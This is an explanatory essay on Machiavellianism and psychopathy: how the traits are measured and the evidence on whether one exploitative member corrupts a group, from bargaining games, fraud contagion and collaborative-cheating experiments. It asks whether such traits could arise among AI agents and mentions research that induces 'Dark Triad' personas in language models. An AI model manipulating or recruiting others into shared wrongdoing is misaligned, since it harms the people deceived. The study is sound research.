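# Machiavellian and psychopathic members of groups, and whether such traits could arise among AI agents

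## What Machiavellianism and psychopathy are and how they are measured

Machiavellianism and psychopathy are personality traits that psychologists associate with exploiting other people. Someone high in Machiavellianism is cynical, plans how to manipulate others and will use any means that works. Someone high in psychopathy is callous and feels little remorse, and in many accounts also acts on impulse and breaks rules. Psychologists have studied both traits in students, offenders, employees and managers, and AI researchers have recently used the same traits, and the questionnaires that measure them, to study language models.

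In a hypothetical but unremarkable case, a sales manager whose bonus depends on quarterly figures asks a junior colleague to backdate a contract. The junior gets public thanks and a small share of the bonus. The next quarter, the manager needs three contracts backdated and a clerk in accounts who will ignore the false dates. Within a year, six people have signed something they would not want an auditor to read, none of them can report the scheme without reporting themselves, and the manager has left for a better job. An exploitative member is a person or AI agent that gains at the expense of others in its group, whatever the cause. The manager fits this definition but may be either a psychopath or a fairly ordinary person with a badly designed bonus.

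### The three traits and why they go together

The psychologist Richard Christie began the study of Machiavellianism by taking statements from Machiavelli's books and testing whether people differed reliably in how much they agreed with them. They did, and those who agreed more tended to behave more coldly and manipulatively, both in the laboratory and outside it (Paulhus and Williams, 2002, *The Dark Triad of personality*). Psychopathy began as a clinical diagnosis, which *Dark Personalities in the Workplace* (Schyns, Braun and Wisse, 2019) traces to a 1941 description by Hervey Cleckley. Later researchers drew two core problems from that description: a shallow emotional life (little guilt, anxiety or empathy) and poor self-control. Narcissism, the third Dark Triad trait, also began as a diagnosis, and its everyday version keeps the grandiosity, the sense of entitlement and the wish to dominate.

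By 2002 researchers had reported overlaps between each pair of the three traits, narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and some suspected that outside clinical settings they were all the same trait. Paulhus and Williams tested this by giving 245 psychology students a standard scale for each trait, an intelligence test and a questionnaire on the "Big Five", the broad dimensions of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Scores on the three traits correlated at between .25 and .50. Two scales that correlate at .50 share a quarter of their variance, so the traits overlapped considerably but were far from identical. Low agreeableness was the only Big Five result common to all three. Only psychopathy was associated with low neuroticism. Narcissists overrated their own intelligence, as did psychopaths to a lesser extent, but Machiavellians did not.

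The name "Dark Triad" refers to Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which are distinct but similar traits. Their similarity is a reason to measure all three at once, because otherwise an effect of psychopathy may be mistaken for an effect of Machiavellianism.

The participants were students, and their scores are not diagnoses. The standard instrument for clinical psychopathy is Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, which Paulhus and Williams call the gold standard. A trained assessor completes it, so the result does not depend on what people are willing to say about themselves. Paulhus and Williams used a self-report scale derived from it. Hare assembled the scale from items that separated clinically diagnosed psychopaths from other people, and researchers later validated it in non-criminal samples. Schyns and colleagues point out that workplace research mostly treats the dark traits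 as matters of degree, spread through the population much as other traits are. In such research, "psychopaths" usually refers to people who scored higher than others in the same sample.

### How the questionnaires work

The MACH-IV, Christie's 20-item scale from 1970, is still the classic measure of Machiavellianism. Respondents rate how much they agree with statements such as (in paraphrase) that the best way to handle people is to tell them what they would like to hear, an item that appears in *A Darker Shade of Love*, a study of law students' romantic ideals. In the common version, answers run from 1 for full disagreement to 7 for full agreement. Ten items favor the Machiavellian view and ten oppose it, so scorers reverse the answers to the opposing ten, turning a 7 into a 1, and then add up the points plus a constant of 20. Scores range from 40 to 160, according to *Machiavellianism and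 Adult Attachment in General Interpersonal Relationships and Close Relationships*. Someone who gave the neutral answer to every item would score 100, and the median in that study's university sample was 98. Paulhus and Williams used five-point answers, so their raw scores can't be compared directly with these. Miller, Nicols and Konopaske (2019), in *Measurement invariance tests of revisions to archaically worded items*, rewrote eight items in modern English because the originals contained idioms and references that readers today may not follow.

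The Short Dark Triad (SD3) measures all three traits with 27 items, nine for each. A typical Machiavellianism item is that it is wise to keep information about people to use against them later. Answers run from 1 to 5. Scorers reverse the answers to the few items worded in the opposite direction, then average the nine answers for each trait. In the samples used to validate the scale, average scores ran from about 2.9 to 3.4 for Machiavellianism and from roughly 2.0 to 2.4 for psychopathy, so a 3 for Machiavellianism is ordinary. A prudent person might well agree with some Machiavellianism items, such as not telling everyone your secrets.

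Manipulative people may lie when asked whether they manipulate others. Anonymity helps, and so does comparing their answers with other people's opinions of them. In one small validation study, 65 people filled in the SD3 and an acquaintance rated each of them separately. The two sets of scores correlated at between .34 and .57 for the three traits, which is decent agreement for a nine-item scale. However, the acquaintances' ratings separated the traits less well than the self-reports did, since people they rated as psychopathic scored high on all three.

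The Affective and Cognitive Measure of Empathy (ACME) measures empathy, which the trait scales touch only indirectly. EMERGE, an online collection of survey measures, lists all 36 items, in three groups of twelve. "Cognitive empathy" items concern reading other people, such as noticing when someone is afraid. "Affect resonance" items concern caring about what one notices. "Affective dissonance" items describe having the wrong feeling, such as finding it funny when somebody is humiliated. Answers run from 1 to 5, so each group yields a sum between 12 and 60, and a higher score always means more empathy. The dissonance score is easy to misread because every item in that group is reverse-scored. A person who strongly agrees that humiliation is funny gets 1 point for that item, so a low total indicates someone who enjoys other people's pain.

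### Knowing what others feel, and minding

Cognitive empathy is the ability to recognise and predict what others feel. Affective empathy is the tendency to share those feelings or be moved by them. A manipulator would benefit from having the first and little of the second. The sales manager has to guess that the junior colleague wants approval and that the clerk fears a row, and has to time each request accordingly. Sharing the junior's dread on the night before an audit would only get in the way. Affective empathy makes it unpleasant to hurt people, so someone who barely feels it can use what he knows about them with less discomfort. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about machines in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They say that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on inferring what people feel, with nothing that corresponds to sharing it.

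The evidence fits half of this picture well. *Cold hearts and dark minds* (Shukla and Upadhyay, 2025) pooled 14 studies with 5,328 participants and found that affective empathy correlated negatively with psychopathy (−.35), Machiavellianism (−.29) and, more weakly, narcissism (−.13). Cognitive empathy had a correlation of only −.09 with Machiavellianism, which is under one per cent of the variance, and its correlation with narcissism could not be distinguished from zero. Studies disagree about cognitive empathy in psychopathy. Many clinical studies describe it as intact, but Shukla and Upadhyay cite a recent meta-analysis that found deficits in both kinds of empathy.

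The average high scorer on Machiavellianism seems to read people about as well as anyone else, or very slightly worse, and to care less about their feelings. That may be enough for manipulation. These findings give little support to the idea, common in popular books, that psychopaths are brilliant at reading minds. However, the studies relied mostly on questionnaires, and people who report high empathy do not reliably show the skill when tested. The ACME's cognitive items have the same weakness, because they record how good people think they are at reading others.

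### Does Machiavellianism differ from psychopathy?

Researchers have struggled to separate Machiavellianism from psychopathy in their data, as *Measuring the dark triad* (Knitter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes. In theory, Machiavellians plan, wait and protect their reputations, while psychopaths take what is available now. But in one study that combined several questionnaires, the factors for the two traits shared nearly 80 per cent of their variance, and meta-analysts have concluded that Machiavellianism scales actually measure psychopathy. The result that fits the theory least well concerns conscientiousness, which includes self-discipline and planning. Machiavellians should be high in it, yet people who score high on the usual Machiavellianism scales tend to be low in it. In the 2002 student sample, conscientiousness already correlated more negatively with the MACH-IV (−.34)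 than with the psychopathy scale (−.24).

Part of the problem lies in the items. The SD3 has a Machiavellianism item about waiting for the right moment to get back at people, and a psychopathy item about how payback should be fast and nasty. In theory, the timing distinguishes the two traits, but a vengeful respondent will probably agree with both items. Knitter and colleagues identify the revenge items as one place where the two scales overlap.

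Some behavioural evidence supports the distinction. *Caring across Boundaries versus Keeping Boundaries Intact* describes an economic game in which players divided money with another person, sometimes under threat of punishment. High Machiavellians gave the least when nobody could punish them, gave much more when somebody could, and took home more money overall. Their brain activity suggested close attention to the threat, whereas psychopathic people tend to disregard such signals. The theory predicts this difference. Still, Knitter and colleagues warn that the outcomes linked to each trait seem to depend on the questionnaire a study uses, so a few favourable experiments are not enough to establish the distinction.

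Other researchers have rewritten the scales. The SD4, successor to the SD3, has new Machiavellianism items and adds a scale for sadism. In the SD4, Machiavellianism and psychopathy share only 18 to 24 per cent of their variance, but psychopathy overlaps heavily with sadism. The Five Factor Machiavellianism Inventory is longer, at 52 items. *Manipulation and Instability*, a survey of about a thousand adults, lists its three components as antagonism, agency (roughly, confident drive) and planfulness. One planfulness item in *Climbing the Dark Ladder* is about liking to weigh consequences before a decision. Such items restore planning to the measurement of Machiavellianism, but an orderly, self-assured and decent person also scores points on two of the three components, so a total score needs to be interpreted with some care.

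The new scales show that psychologists can write a questionnaire that distinguishes the two traits, but most existing findings rest on the old scales. When a study attributes a behavior to Machiavellians based on MACH-IV or SD3 scores and doesn't control for psychopathy, the safer interpretation is that callous, antagonistic people behaved that way.

### Is there a "dark core"?

Machiavellianism, psychopathy and narcissism may overlap because they are forms of a single disposition that underlies all the dark traits. Lulla and colleagues describe this dark core as a tendency to maximise one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or even provoking harm to others.

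The usual statistical support comes from what psychometricians call a bifactor model. It splits each answer on a questionnaire into three uncorrelated parts:

answer = (weight × general factor) + (weight × specific factor) + remainder

The general factor influences every item, each specific factor influences only the items of one trait, and the remaining variance is specific to each item. This model often fits dark-trait data better than competing models, and researchers have tended to interpret the general factor as the core of these traits. Knitter and colleagues think this is a mistake. The model makes sense when the facets are interchangeable, as when researchers observe narcissistic behaviour in randomly chosen social situations. The general factor is then what persists across situations, and the specific factors are what each situation adds. But Paulhus and Williams chose the three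 Dark Triad traits for theoretical reasons. When researchers fit the model to these traits, the specific factors often have weights that are near zero or negative, and the meaning of the general factor can change from one sample to the next.

The three traits may still have a common cause. Knitter and colleagues propose naming a candidate, measuring it directly and seeing how much of the overlap it explains. Candidates include low agreeableness and callousness. In a study of 318 adults, Lulla and colleagues found that affective dissonance was the empathy deficit common to all three traits.

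A callous person harms others when it benefits him, while someone who enjoys their distress might do so even when it leaves him worse off. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tried to separate the two. Students played a game in which they could blast an opponent with noise, and the opponent never blasted back. When blasting took no effort, psychopathy, narcissism and sadism all predicted louder blasts. When students had to count letters in nonsense text before each blast, only sadism predicted who would do the work. The sample was small, with 71 students across both conditions. But if the result holds, people high in the Dark Triad mostly harm others as a means to something else, and they may stop when it no longer benefits them.

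### Trait, strategy and role

That last possibility raises the question of whether exploitation is a trait, a strategy or a role. A trait is a disposition that stays fairly stable across situations. A strategy is a rule for acting, such as "cheat if nobody can punish you". A role is a part that someone plays on request. The manager who arranged the backdated contracts could fit any of the three. If the conduct reflects a trait, it should be similar in the manager's next job and at home. If it is a strategy, it should change when the bonus scheme changes. If the manager was only doing what head office asked, it should end when head office stops asking.

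The categories overlap, most of all for Machiavellianism. Christie and Florence Geis defined it as a "strategy of social conduct", but psychologists then measured it as a trait. The players who gave generously under threat and kept the money otherwise were following a rule, but their questionnaire scores had predicted which of them would follow it. A stable disposition can be a readiness to change behaviour when the payoffs change, so good behaviour under supervision is weak evidence that someone lacks the trait. Schyns and colleagues add that Machiavellianism has a substantial environmental component, so a high score may partly reflect how a person has adapted to their surroundings. Evolutionary explanations go further and describe exploitation as a strategy that can persist because it benefits the exploiter.

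The same three words apply to machines, but some other terms are needed too. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers and hold conversations. An AI agent is an AI system, now usually a language model, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools or exchanging messages. Several agents that interact form an AI collective. A persona is a consistent character that a model expresses in its answers and choices. Researchers can ask for a persona in the instructions, which comes closest to assigning a role. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, so that the persona remains without being requested. Or they can steer the model by altering its internal activations while it runs, for instance along a "persona vector", a pattern of activation that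 corresponds to a personality trait. Several groups have also given language models the SD3, but a model that answers its 27 questions will get a score whether or not a trait underlies the answers.

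## The view that one exploitative member can corrupt a group

On this view, the sales manager caused what happened. If an average person had held the same job with the same bonus, the junior colleague would have put the right date on the contract and the clerk would have filed it. Wherever the manager works next, a few more people will sign things they shouldn't. The proverb about the bad apple expresses the same idea. There is evidence for it, though many of the researchers who collected that evidence were studying something slightly different.

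Part of the problem with this view is the word "corrupt", which implies that the other members do wrong themselves. A member who takes too large a share leaves the others poorer, and a lazy or unpleasant one may demoralise them, but in neither case have the others done anything wrong. The manager's colleagues did do wrong, by falsifying records. It is much easier to show that one person makes a group poorer or unhappier than that one person makes its members dishonest.

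### Bargaining for ten dollars

The best evidence that a Machiavellian can sway a small group comes from laboratory experiments. *Studies in Machiavellianism* (Christie and Geis, 1970) reports a long series of them, testing whether people who score high on Machiavellianism succeed when they try to manipulate others. In the Ten Dollar Game, three people sat at a table with ten one-dollar bills. Any two who agreed on how to divide the money could keep it, and the third got nothing. Each group had one high, one middle and one low scorer on Machiavellianism.

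No agreement in this game is safe. If two players settle on five dollars each, the third can offer one of them six and keep four, and the player left out can then make a counter-offer. Suppose the three would receive x, y and z dollars. For no pair to have a reason to break away, x + y, x + z and y + z must each be at least 10. Adding these conditions gives 2(x + y + z) ≥ 30, but there are only ten dollars to divide, so the left side is 20. The rules therefore give nobody an advantage, and the result depends on who persuades whom and who stays calm.

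High scorers won the most by a wide margin, middle scorers came second, and low scorers often left with very little. All three players had the same bargaining position, so the difference must have come from the players themselves.

High scorers did no better than anyone else in tightly structured tasks. In the Con Game, a longer bargaining game in which cards gave the players unequal power, they gained more when players could not see one another's cards. Christie and Geis concluded that high scorers do best when they deal with people face to face, when the rules leave room to improvise, and when the situation stirs up feelings irrelevant to winning. Those feelings distract other people, while high scorers keep thinking about the money. The sales manager's case met all three conditions: the request was made in person, there was no fixed procedure for dating contracts, and the junior badly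 wanted approval.

Still, nobody in the Ten Dollar Game did anything wrong. Players win by cutting out the third player, and the partner in the winning pair was playing well. Palomaki (2016), in *Machiavelli as a poker mate*, argues more broadly that economic games are too simple to fully model real behaviour. The paper mentions an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In a single round, high scorers accepted unfair offers more often than low scorers, which makes sense if they only care about the money, but high scorers resisted exploitation when the game was repeated. They seem good at looking after their own interests, which is useful for corrupting a group but isn't the same as corrupting one.

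### How one member could draw in the others

The manager would first choose targets and win them over, and the evidence for these steps comes mainly from case studies. Paul Babiak, an organisational psychologist, and Robert Hare, who devised the Psychopathy Checklist, collected the best-known ones in their book *Snakes in Suits* (2006). In their accounts, a newcomer works out who has influence or something else worth having, charms those people and drops them once they stop being useful. The cases show how this can happen, but not how often the method works, because consultants hear about manipulators who did serious damage and rarely about those whose colleagues quickly saw through them. The findings on empathy also count a little against the idea that manipulators are expert at picking victims, since high scorers on Machiavellianism seem to read people no better than anyone else and may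 just try more people.

Forming a coalition has much better experimental support, because the Ten Dollar Game measures it directly. An exploiter in an office doesn't need to win over everyone. The manager needed a junior to write the date and a clerk to ignore it. Everyone else could remain honest as long as they didn't look.

A coalition may also make it easier to redefine what counts as acceptable. Kubinski's *Coalitional Bargaining over Fairness* tested this in a group game where players had one of two roles with competing interests and voted on how to divide a reward. The theory was that people want moral principles that serve their own interests but that others will also agree with, so they should lean further towards self-interest when a coalition shares that interest. The experiment gave this only qualified support. Ambiguity probably helps as well. When people aren't sure how to classify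 an act, they tend to choose the more flattering category to protect their opinion of themselves, according to research reviewed in *The Contagion of Unethical Pro-organizational Behavior* (Zhang, He and Sun, 2018). For example, someone might describe backdating a contract as "getting the paperwork into the right quarter", which sounds more like tidiness than fraud.

A helper who then receives a share of the gains becomes an accomplice. Experiments support this step too, but they mostly involve ordinary people, who cheat readily when a lie pays both them and a partner. In the office, the effect should grow over time, because each signature makes it riskier for the junior to report the manager, while the bonus for signing again stays at least as large. A callous manager might plan this, but a thoughtless one could cause it by accident, so the others' complicity is weak evidence about the manager's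 personality.

The evidence that exploitative members corrupt groups by punishing dissent again comes mostly from case studies. In the game where high Machiavellians gave more under threat, punishment had the opposite effect, making selfish players behave better. An exploiter who controls bonuses or references could presumably use the same threat to keep honest colleagues quiet, but that is an extrapolation.

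### From a bad apple to a failing group

Organisational psychologists have worked out in more detail how one person damages a group that can't remove them. *How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Felps, Mitchell and Byington, 2006) reviews earlier research and combines it into a model. It defines a "bad apple" as someone who persistently withholds effort, expresses a negative mood or attitude, or breaks norms of respect, for instance by mocking or publicly embarrassing people.

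Teammates usually start by trying to change the person. In the Hawthorne studies, which examined factory work, men who caught a colleague slacking hit him on the upper arm and criticised his laziness, and this worked better than supervision or incentives. If persuasion fails, teammates may expel the person or rearrange the work so that they no longer depend on him. Felps and his co-authors expect little lasting harm if either response works.

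The serious trouble starts when teammates can neither reform nor remove the offender, who may have seniority, friends higher up, a skill that nobody else has or control over rewards. Teammates then start protecting themselves. A shirker makes them feel unfairly treated, a gloomy colleague lowers their mood, and a rude one destroys their trust. They may respond by losing their temper, taking quiet revenge, pretending that nothing is wrong, looking for distractions or withdrawing from the group. In one set of interviews that Felps and colleagues cite, 12 per cent of people who had suffered incivility at work said they had quit because of it.

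These reactions become a group problem as more people have bad encounters and the effects add up. They also spread when people copy what they see or take out their anger on someone uninvolved. People discuss the events with one another too, and if they conclude that the group can no longer enforce its rules, they may stop wanting to belong to it. Cooperation and motivation fall, which lowers performance. The model predicts stronger effects when the bad behaviour is intense, when members depend heavily on each other's work, when the group has recently failed and when teammates have poor coping skills.

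The evidence that a single member matters this much is suggestive. In a study of 51 manufacturing teams, those whose least agreeable member scored lower on agreeableness tended to have more conflict (r = −.51) and a weaker sense that everyone did a fair share of the work (r = .62). These "worst member" scores predicted such outcomes better than the team's average did. In an experiment, groups of socially anxious people produced 45.8 ideas on average and groups of calm people 85.5. Groups with two of each produced 53.2, well below the midpoint of about 66. Felps and colleagues consider this kind of evidence inadequate because most of the findings were incidental to the original studies and personality is only an indirect guide to how someone behaves at work.

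Experiments that manipulate behaviour directly are more convincing. In one that the review describes, a single player who kept free riding caused teammates' contributions to fall steeply. Another used an actor trained to display good or bad moods, and teammates partly adopted whichever mood they saw. The experimenter predicted that bad moods would spread more completely than good ones, but they did not. This result fits poorly with a model that relies on bad behaviour having more influence than good.

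A larger difficulty is that Felps and colleagues exclude theft, cheating and sabotage from their definition, on the grounds that these harm the organisation rather than teammates. Their model explains how a group falls apart, but the sales manager's group stayed together and hit its targets. A charming manager who hands out praise and a share of the bonus would cause little of the anger and distrust on which most of the model depends. Only the part about copying applies easily to shared wrongdoing.

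Popular accounts often claim that one bad apple makes a group perform 30 to 40 per cent worse. People usually credit the figure to later laboratory work in which an actor joined a team and played the bad apple, rather than to the 2006 review. An abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, describes a doctoral project of this kind, with planted actors in a laboratory, a second study using video scenes, and a questionnaire for workers. The abstract contains predictions but no results. The figure should not count as evidence until someone can establish what the task was, how many teams took part and what the comparison teams did.

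### Mixing high and low scorers

Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth (2019), in *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*, varied how many members of a group scored high on psychopathy and measured how well the whole group cooperated. They gave students a 40-item questionnaire and put 190 of them into groups of 5 to 11. High scorers made up none, about 20 per cent or about half of each group.

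The players in each group formed a ring, so that everyone had two neighbours, and they played 50 rounds. In each round, a player either helped both neighbours, spending 10 points on each to give them 60 apiece, or helped neither. If everyone helped, each player gained 100 points a round (120 received minus 20 spent). A player who did nothing while both neighbours helped gained 120, so although cooperation was good for the group, each player could do slightly better by not helping.

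Half-and-half groups cooperated significantly less than groups of low scorers. In the simplest statistical model, the odds that a player would cooperate were about 40 per cent of the odds in the low-scoring groups. Groups with 20 per cent high scorers, or about two people in a group of nine, also cooperated somewhat less, but the overall difference was not statistically significant and could easily have been chance. The experiment gives no clear support to the claim that one bad member is enough, and Testori and colleagues conclude that it takes a substantial proportion.

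They also argue that high scorers changed the behaviour of the people around them. When they added individual psychopathy scores to the analysis, those scores did not significantly predict cooperation, but membership of a half-and-half group still did. Players who said they had adjusted to their neighbours' behaviour also cooperated much less than those who said they hadn't. This is consistent with a few people refusing to help, their neighbours refusing in return, and the refusals spreading around the ring.

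That story involves no manipulation. The players chose at separate computers and could not see each other's screens, so nobody could flatter, threaten or recruit anyone. Anyone who refuses to pay, for whatever reason, could set off the same chain. The half-and-half groups were also less cooperative in the first dozen rounds, so at least part of the gap did not need long to spread.

The personality side of the result is also open to doubt. "High" meant the top quarter of this sample, whose scores ran only from 85 to 111 and were well below those in two comparison studies. Only one component of psychopathy, fearless dominance, correlated with less cooperation. The correlation was weak (−.16), and fearless dominance is closer to boldness than to callousness. Coldheartedness and self-centred impulsivity, which sound more like exploitation, showed no significant correlation with cooperation. The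 statistical models also allowed for differences between individuals but not for the influence of players in the same ring on one another. With only 23 groups, the uncertainty is probably larger than the reported significance levels suggest.

### Advisers who got new colleagues

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether dishonest people corrupt their colleagues. Dishonest people may seek out dishonest firms, or a bad firm may corrupt each of its employees separately. *Is Fraud Contagious?* (Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, 2015) avoids much of this problem by studying American financial advisers whose firms merged, because a merger gives people new colleagues they did not choose.

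In their illustration, a firm with branches in Atlanta, Boston and Chicago merges with one that has branches in Boston, Chicago and Detroit. The two Boston offices combine, as do the two Chicago offices. Only the first firm's Boston advisers have a history of fraud. The second firm's Boston advisers now work beside them, while its Chicago advisers get new colleagues with clean records. Both groups came from the same firm and went through the same merger, so if the Boston group then commits more fraud than the Chicago group, the firm or the merger itself is unlikely to be the reason.

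Dimmock and colleagues applied this comparison to 483 mergers between 1999 and 2011. They measured fraud by customer complaints that had not been withdrawn or dismissed, such as those about unauthorised trades, misleading claims and excessive trading to earn commission. An adviser whose new colleagues had an above-average rate of past fraud was 38 per cent more likely to commit fraud in the next three years. Across the merger sample, only 1.8 per cent of advisers committed fraud in the three years after a merger, so a 38 per cent increase on that rate would mean about seven more offenders per thousand advisers.

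The result held up under several checks. The real effect was more than seven standard deviations above the average effect from 5,000 random reassignments of advisers to branches within the same merged firm. Leaving out supervisors made almost no difference, so the advisers were not simply following a dishonest boss. The effect also held in comparisons of branches of the same firm in the same county. It appeared to be stronger between advisers of similar age or the same ethnicity, as one would expect if people learn from those they spend time with, although the evidence for this was weaker.

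The number of offenders needed is less clear. A branch counted as having a high rate if more than 1.14 per cent of the new colleagues had committed fraud, so one offender among 87 or fewer people was enough. In half of the mergers, the combined branches included no more than 20 advisers from the acquired firm, often spread over several offices. Many of the "high fraud" groups must therefore have contained just one known offender. This is better evidence than Testori's experiment that one member can corrupt a group, although the merger study did not test lone offenders separately.

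Later work on the same question produced similar estimates. Leah Thomas, writing for the careers site Fairygodboss, reports that exposure to a colleague with a history of misconduct made advisers 37 per cent more likely to offend, and that each case led to another 0.59 cases through peers. The later work counted only complaints that ended in a settlement of at least $10,000 or a lost arbitration. Dimmock and Gerken (2018), in *How One Bad Employee Can Corrupt a Whole Team*, add that bad behaviour seems easier to learn than good behaviour. If so, spreading offenders among honest colleagues could do more harm than keeping them together.

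This is strong evidence that misconduct can spread through contact or example. But nobody measured the advisers' personalities, so it isn't evidence about Machiavellians or psychopaths. An offender might have recruited new colleagues, which would require an exploiter. The misconduct might also have spread without an exploiter in any meaningful sense, if an offender explained a technique over lunch, or if colleagues noticed that somebody with several complaints still had a job and concluded that they could get away with it too.

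Police forces raise the same problem. PBS's *Study finds misconduct spreads among police officers like contagion* describes a small group of officers who commit a disproportionate share of misconduct and may repeatedly start it in others, and suggests that forces should discipline them rather than reassign them. *One Bad Apple Spoils the Company*, in strategy+business, comes closer to connecting personality with the spread of bad behavior. It reports research finding that overconfident, self-involved employees who claimed to follow the rules were the most likely to become "toxic", and that workers with more toxic colleagues were more likely to become toxic themselves. But self-involved employees aren't necessarily Machiavellian, and a worker surrounded by several toxic colleagues may be in a bad workplace rather than under one person's influence.

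### Leaders and the people under them

A leader should corrupt a group more easily than an ordinary member can, since leaders assign work and hand out rewards, and subordinates learn from them what the organisation wants. Zhang and colleagues surveyed managers in southern China about their willingness to do wrong for the company's benefit, for example by exaggerating the quality of its products. Four weeks later, they asked the managers' direct subordinates the same questions and got 227 usable responses. More willing managers tended to have more willing subordinates, but the correlation was only .23, which corresponds to about 5 per cent of the variance.

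The link was clear among employees who identified strongly with their manager, to the point of taking praise for the manager as a personal compliment, but it disappeared among those who identified weakly. It was also clear among employees who cared less about being a moral person, and not significant among those who cared more. The result about identification gives some indirect support to the case-study accounts of ingratiation, because a manager who wins personal loyalty would have more influence over what subordinates think is acceptable.

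The survey did not establish that managers caused their subordinates' attitudes. Companies attract certain kinds of people, and the same sales targets may put pressure on both managers and subordinates. The questions were largely about what people would do if the company needed it, so the answers measure willingness more than conduct. The managers did not report on their own Machiavellianism. A loyal manager who lies to customers for the firm would score high on this questionnaire without exploiting anyone on the team.

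Studies that do measure leaders' dark traits often measure outcomes other than misconduct by followers. The research that Testori and colleagues cite on this subject concerns bullying and depression among employees. These are serious harms, but they don't show whether the employees started behaving badly themselves. A meta-analysis by Karen Landay and colleagues (2019) is even less relevant. It tests the popular belief that psychopathic people make successful leaders, and it found only weak relationships between psychopathic traits and either becoming a leader or being an effective one. The sales manager could be a mediocre leader by these measures and still have drawn six people into conduct they need to hide.

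## The view that incentives and norms corrupt groups

If the firm had replaced the sales manager with a randomly chosen employee but kept the bonus scheme, anyone who blames incentives and norms for corruption would expect the backdating to continue. The bonus would still reward it, the junior and the clerk would still benefit, and after a few quarters staff would regard it as the normal way to close the books. Norms are a group's shared expectations about what its members do and approve of. If this view is right, a group can go wrong without an exploitative member, and an AI collective might do so without a planted agent.

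The best support comes from experiments that pair up strangers, give them a reason to cheat together and put nobody in charge.

### Two strangers and two dice

Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, devised the task that later researchers have used most. Two players who cannot see each other each have a die. The opener rolls in private and reports a number. The matcher sees that report, then rolls in private and reports a number too. If the numbers are the same, each player earns that many euros, so a double four pays four euros each. If they differ, neither earns anything. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* adds that each pair played 20 rounds and that a computer picked one round at random for payment.

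Nobody else sees the dice, so the researchers cannot identify individual lies, but they can compare the reports with chance. Whatever number the opener reports, an honest matcher has about a 17 per cent chance of rolling it. Gross and De Dreu (2020) note in *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty* that the pairs reported doubles 82 per cent of the time. This was 48 per cent more often than people who had the same incentive but rolled and reported alone, so having a partner seems to have mattered as well as the money.

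The payoffs give some idea of how the cheating builds up. An honest pair matches one time in six, at an average value of 3.5 euros, and so earns 3.5 × 1/6, or about 58 cents each per round. The same arithmetic gives the average earnings per player when one or both of them lie as much as possible:

| | Honest matcher | Matcher who always matches |
|---|---|---|
| Honest opener | €0.58 | €3.50 |
| Opener who always reports six | €1.00 | €6.00 |

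An opener who lies gains on average only 42 cents a round if the matcher is honest, but €2.50 if the matcher lies too. Each player therefore has more reason to lie if the other does, and neither has to suggest it. An opener who reports three sixes in a row might be lucky, and the matcher can choose whether to treat the third six as an invitation to lie.

The matcher's lie also benefits the opener. *Why people engage in corrupt collaboration* describes a proposal that this kind of cheating arises when the norm of honesty conflicts with the norm of returning favours. If so, people may lie in this game partly out of decency to a partner, which is very different from a psychopathic motive.

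The figure of 82 per cent is unusually high, though. Wouda and colleagues later repeated the main condition and found a smaller effect in the same direction. Across 32 versions of the task that paid both players equally, matchers reported doubles 52 per cent of the time on average. This average is a better guide than the 82 per cent figure, and it is still three times the honest rate.

### When groups cheat more

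The 52 per cent comes from Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative Dishonesty*, who pooled 123 experimental treatments from 34 manuscripts, with 10,923 participants and 21 different tasks. Some groups agreed on a single report, some members reported simultaneously and some took turns. Every task rewarded lying and none punished it. To compare them, Leib and colleagues scored each group on how far it had moved from honesty towards the most profitable lie:

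score = (group's report − report expected if honest) / (highest possible report − report expected if honest)

In the die task, a double four scores (4 − 0.58) / (6 − 0.58), or 63 per cent. The average treatment scored about 36 per cent, and scores ranged from roughly zero to 96. People who cared only about money should have scored close to 100 in every treatment, since they had nothing to fear from lying. Leib and colleagues conclude that concern for one's partners increases dishonesty and that the wish to look honest, to oneself and to others, reduces it.

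Several conditions affected how much groups lied, but few did so consistently. Higher stakes went with more lying only in tasks where members took turns. In those tasks, each extra dollar the group could earn added 1.3 points to the score. Groups scored about 18 points lower when their lies took money from other participants or a charity rather than from the experimenters, but when Leib and colleagues looked at each type of task separately, this effect was significant only where members reported simultaneously. Joint decisions produced somewhat more dishonesty than taking turns, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. All-male groups scored 8 points higher than all-female ones, and older groups scored slightly lower. Whether members gained equally from lying made no significant difference, which may help explain how a small share of a bonus could be enough for a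 junior colleague.

Groups in the field scored 27 points lower than groups in the laboratory, after adjustment for other features of the studies, which makes this research harder to apply to offices. Leib and colleagues suspect that people who sign up for paid experiments care more about the pay and less about looking honest. Nearly all the groups had two or three members, so the finding that group size made no difference is weak evidence about a department of forty. Most of these comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways, so they cannot establish what caused the dishonesty.

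Partners' lies were strongly related. Leib and colleagues called an opener "brazen" if he reported a six in every round, and a matcher brazen if he matched in every round. An honest player would have about a 3 in 10 quadrillion chance of doing either over 20 rounds. Among matchers with a brazen opener, 68 per cent were brazen themselves, compared with 26 per cent of other matchers. Openers and matchers both lied a little more as the game went on. Pairs whose opener reported a six in the first round went on to score 52 per cent on average, compared with 20 per cent for other pairs.

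Some of this is probably contagion, the spread of behaviour from one member to another. But an opener who always reports a six also always offers the largest prize, and matchers lied more when a double was worth more, so a matcher might be responding to the money rather than the example. A brazen partner is not necessary for cheating, since a quarter of the matchers without one cheated in every round.

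### Honest people with dishonest partners

*Ethical Free Riding* (Gross, Leib and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when players in a similar game can change partners. The die roll appeared on a computer screen, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science*, and matching reports again paid both players, more for higher numbers. After several rounds, some participants could choose whether to keep their partner, while the researchers forced others to stay or switch.

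Dishonest people looked for a partner who would also lie. On a conference poster about the experiment, Leib (2017) reports that liars asked to switch partners more often when theirs was honest, and that pairs of liars were very stable. Honest openers didn't lie themselves, but they also didn't leave lying partners, so they profited from their partners' lies. Gross and colleagues call this ethical free riding.

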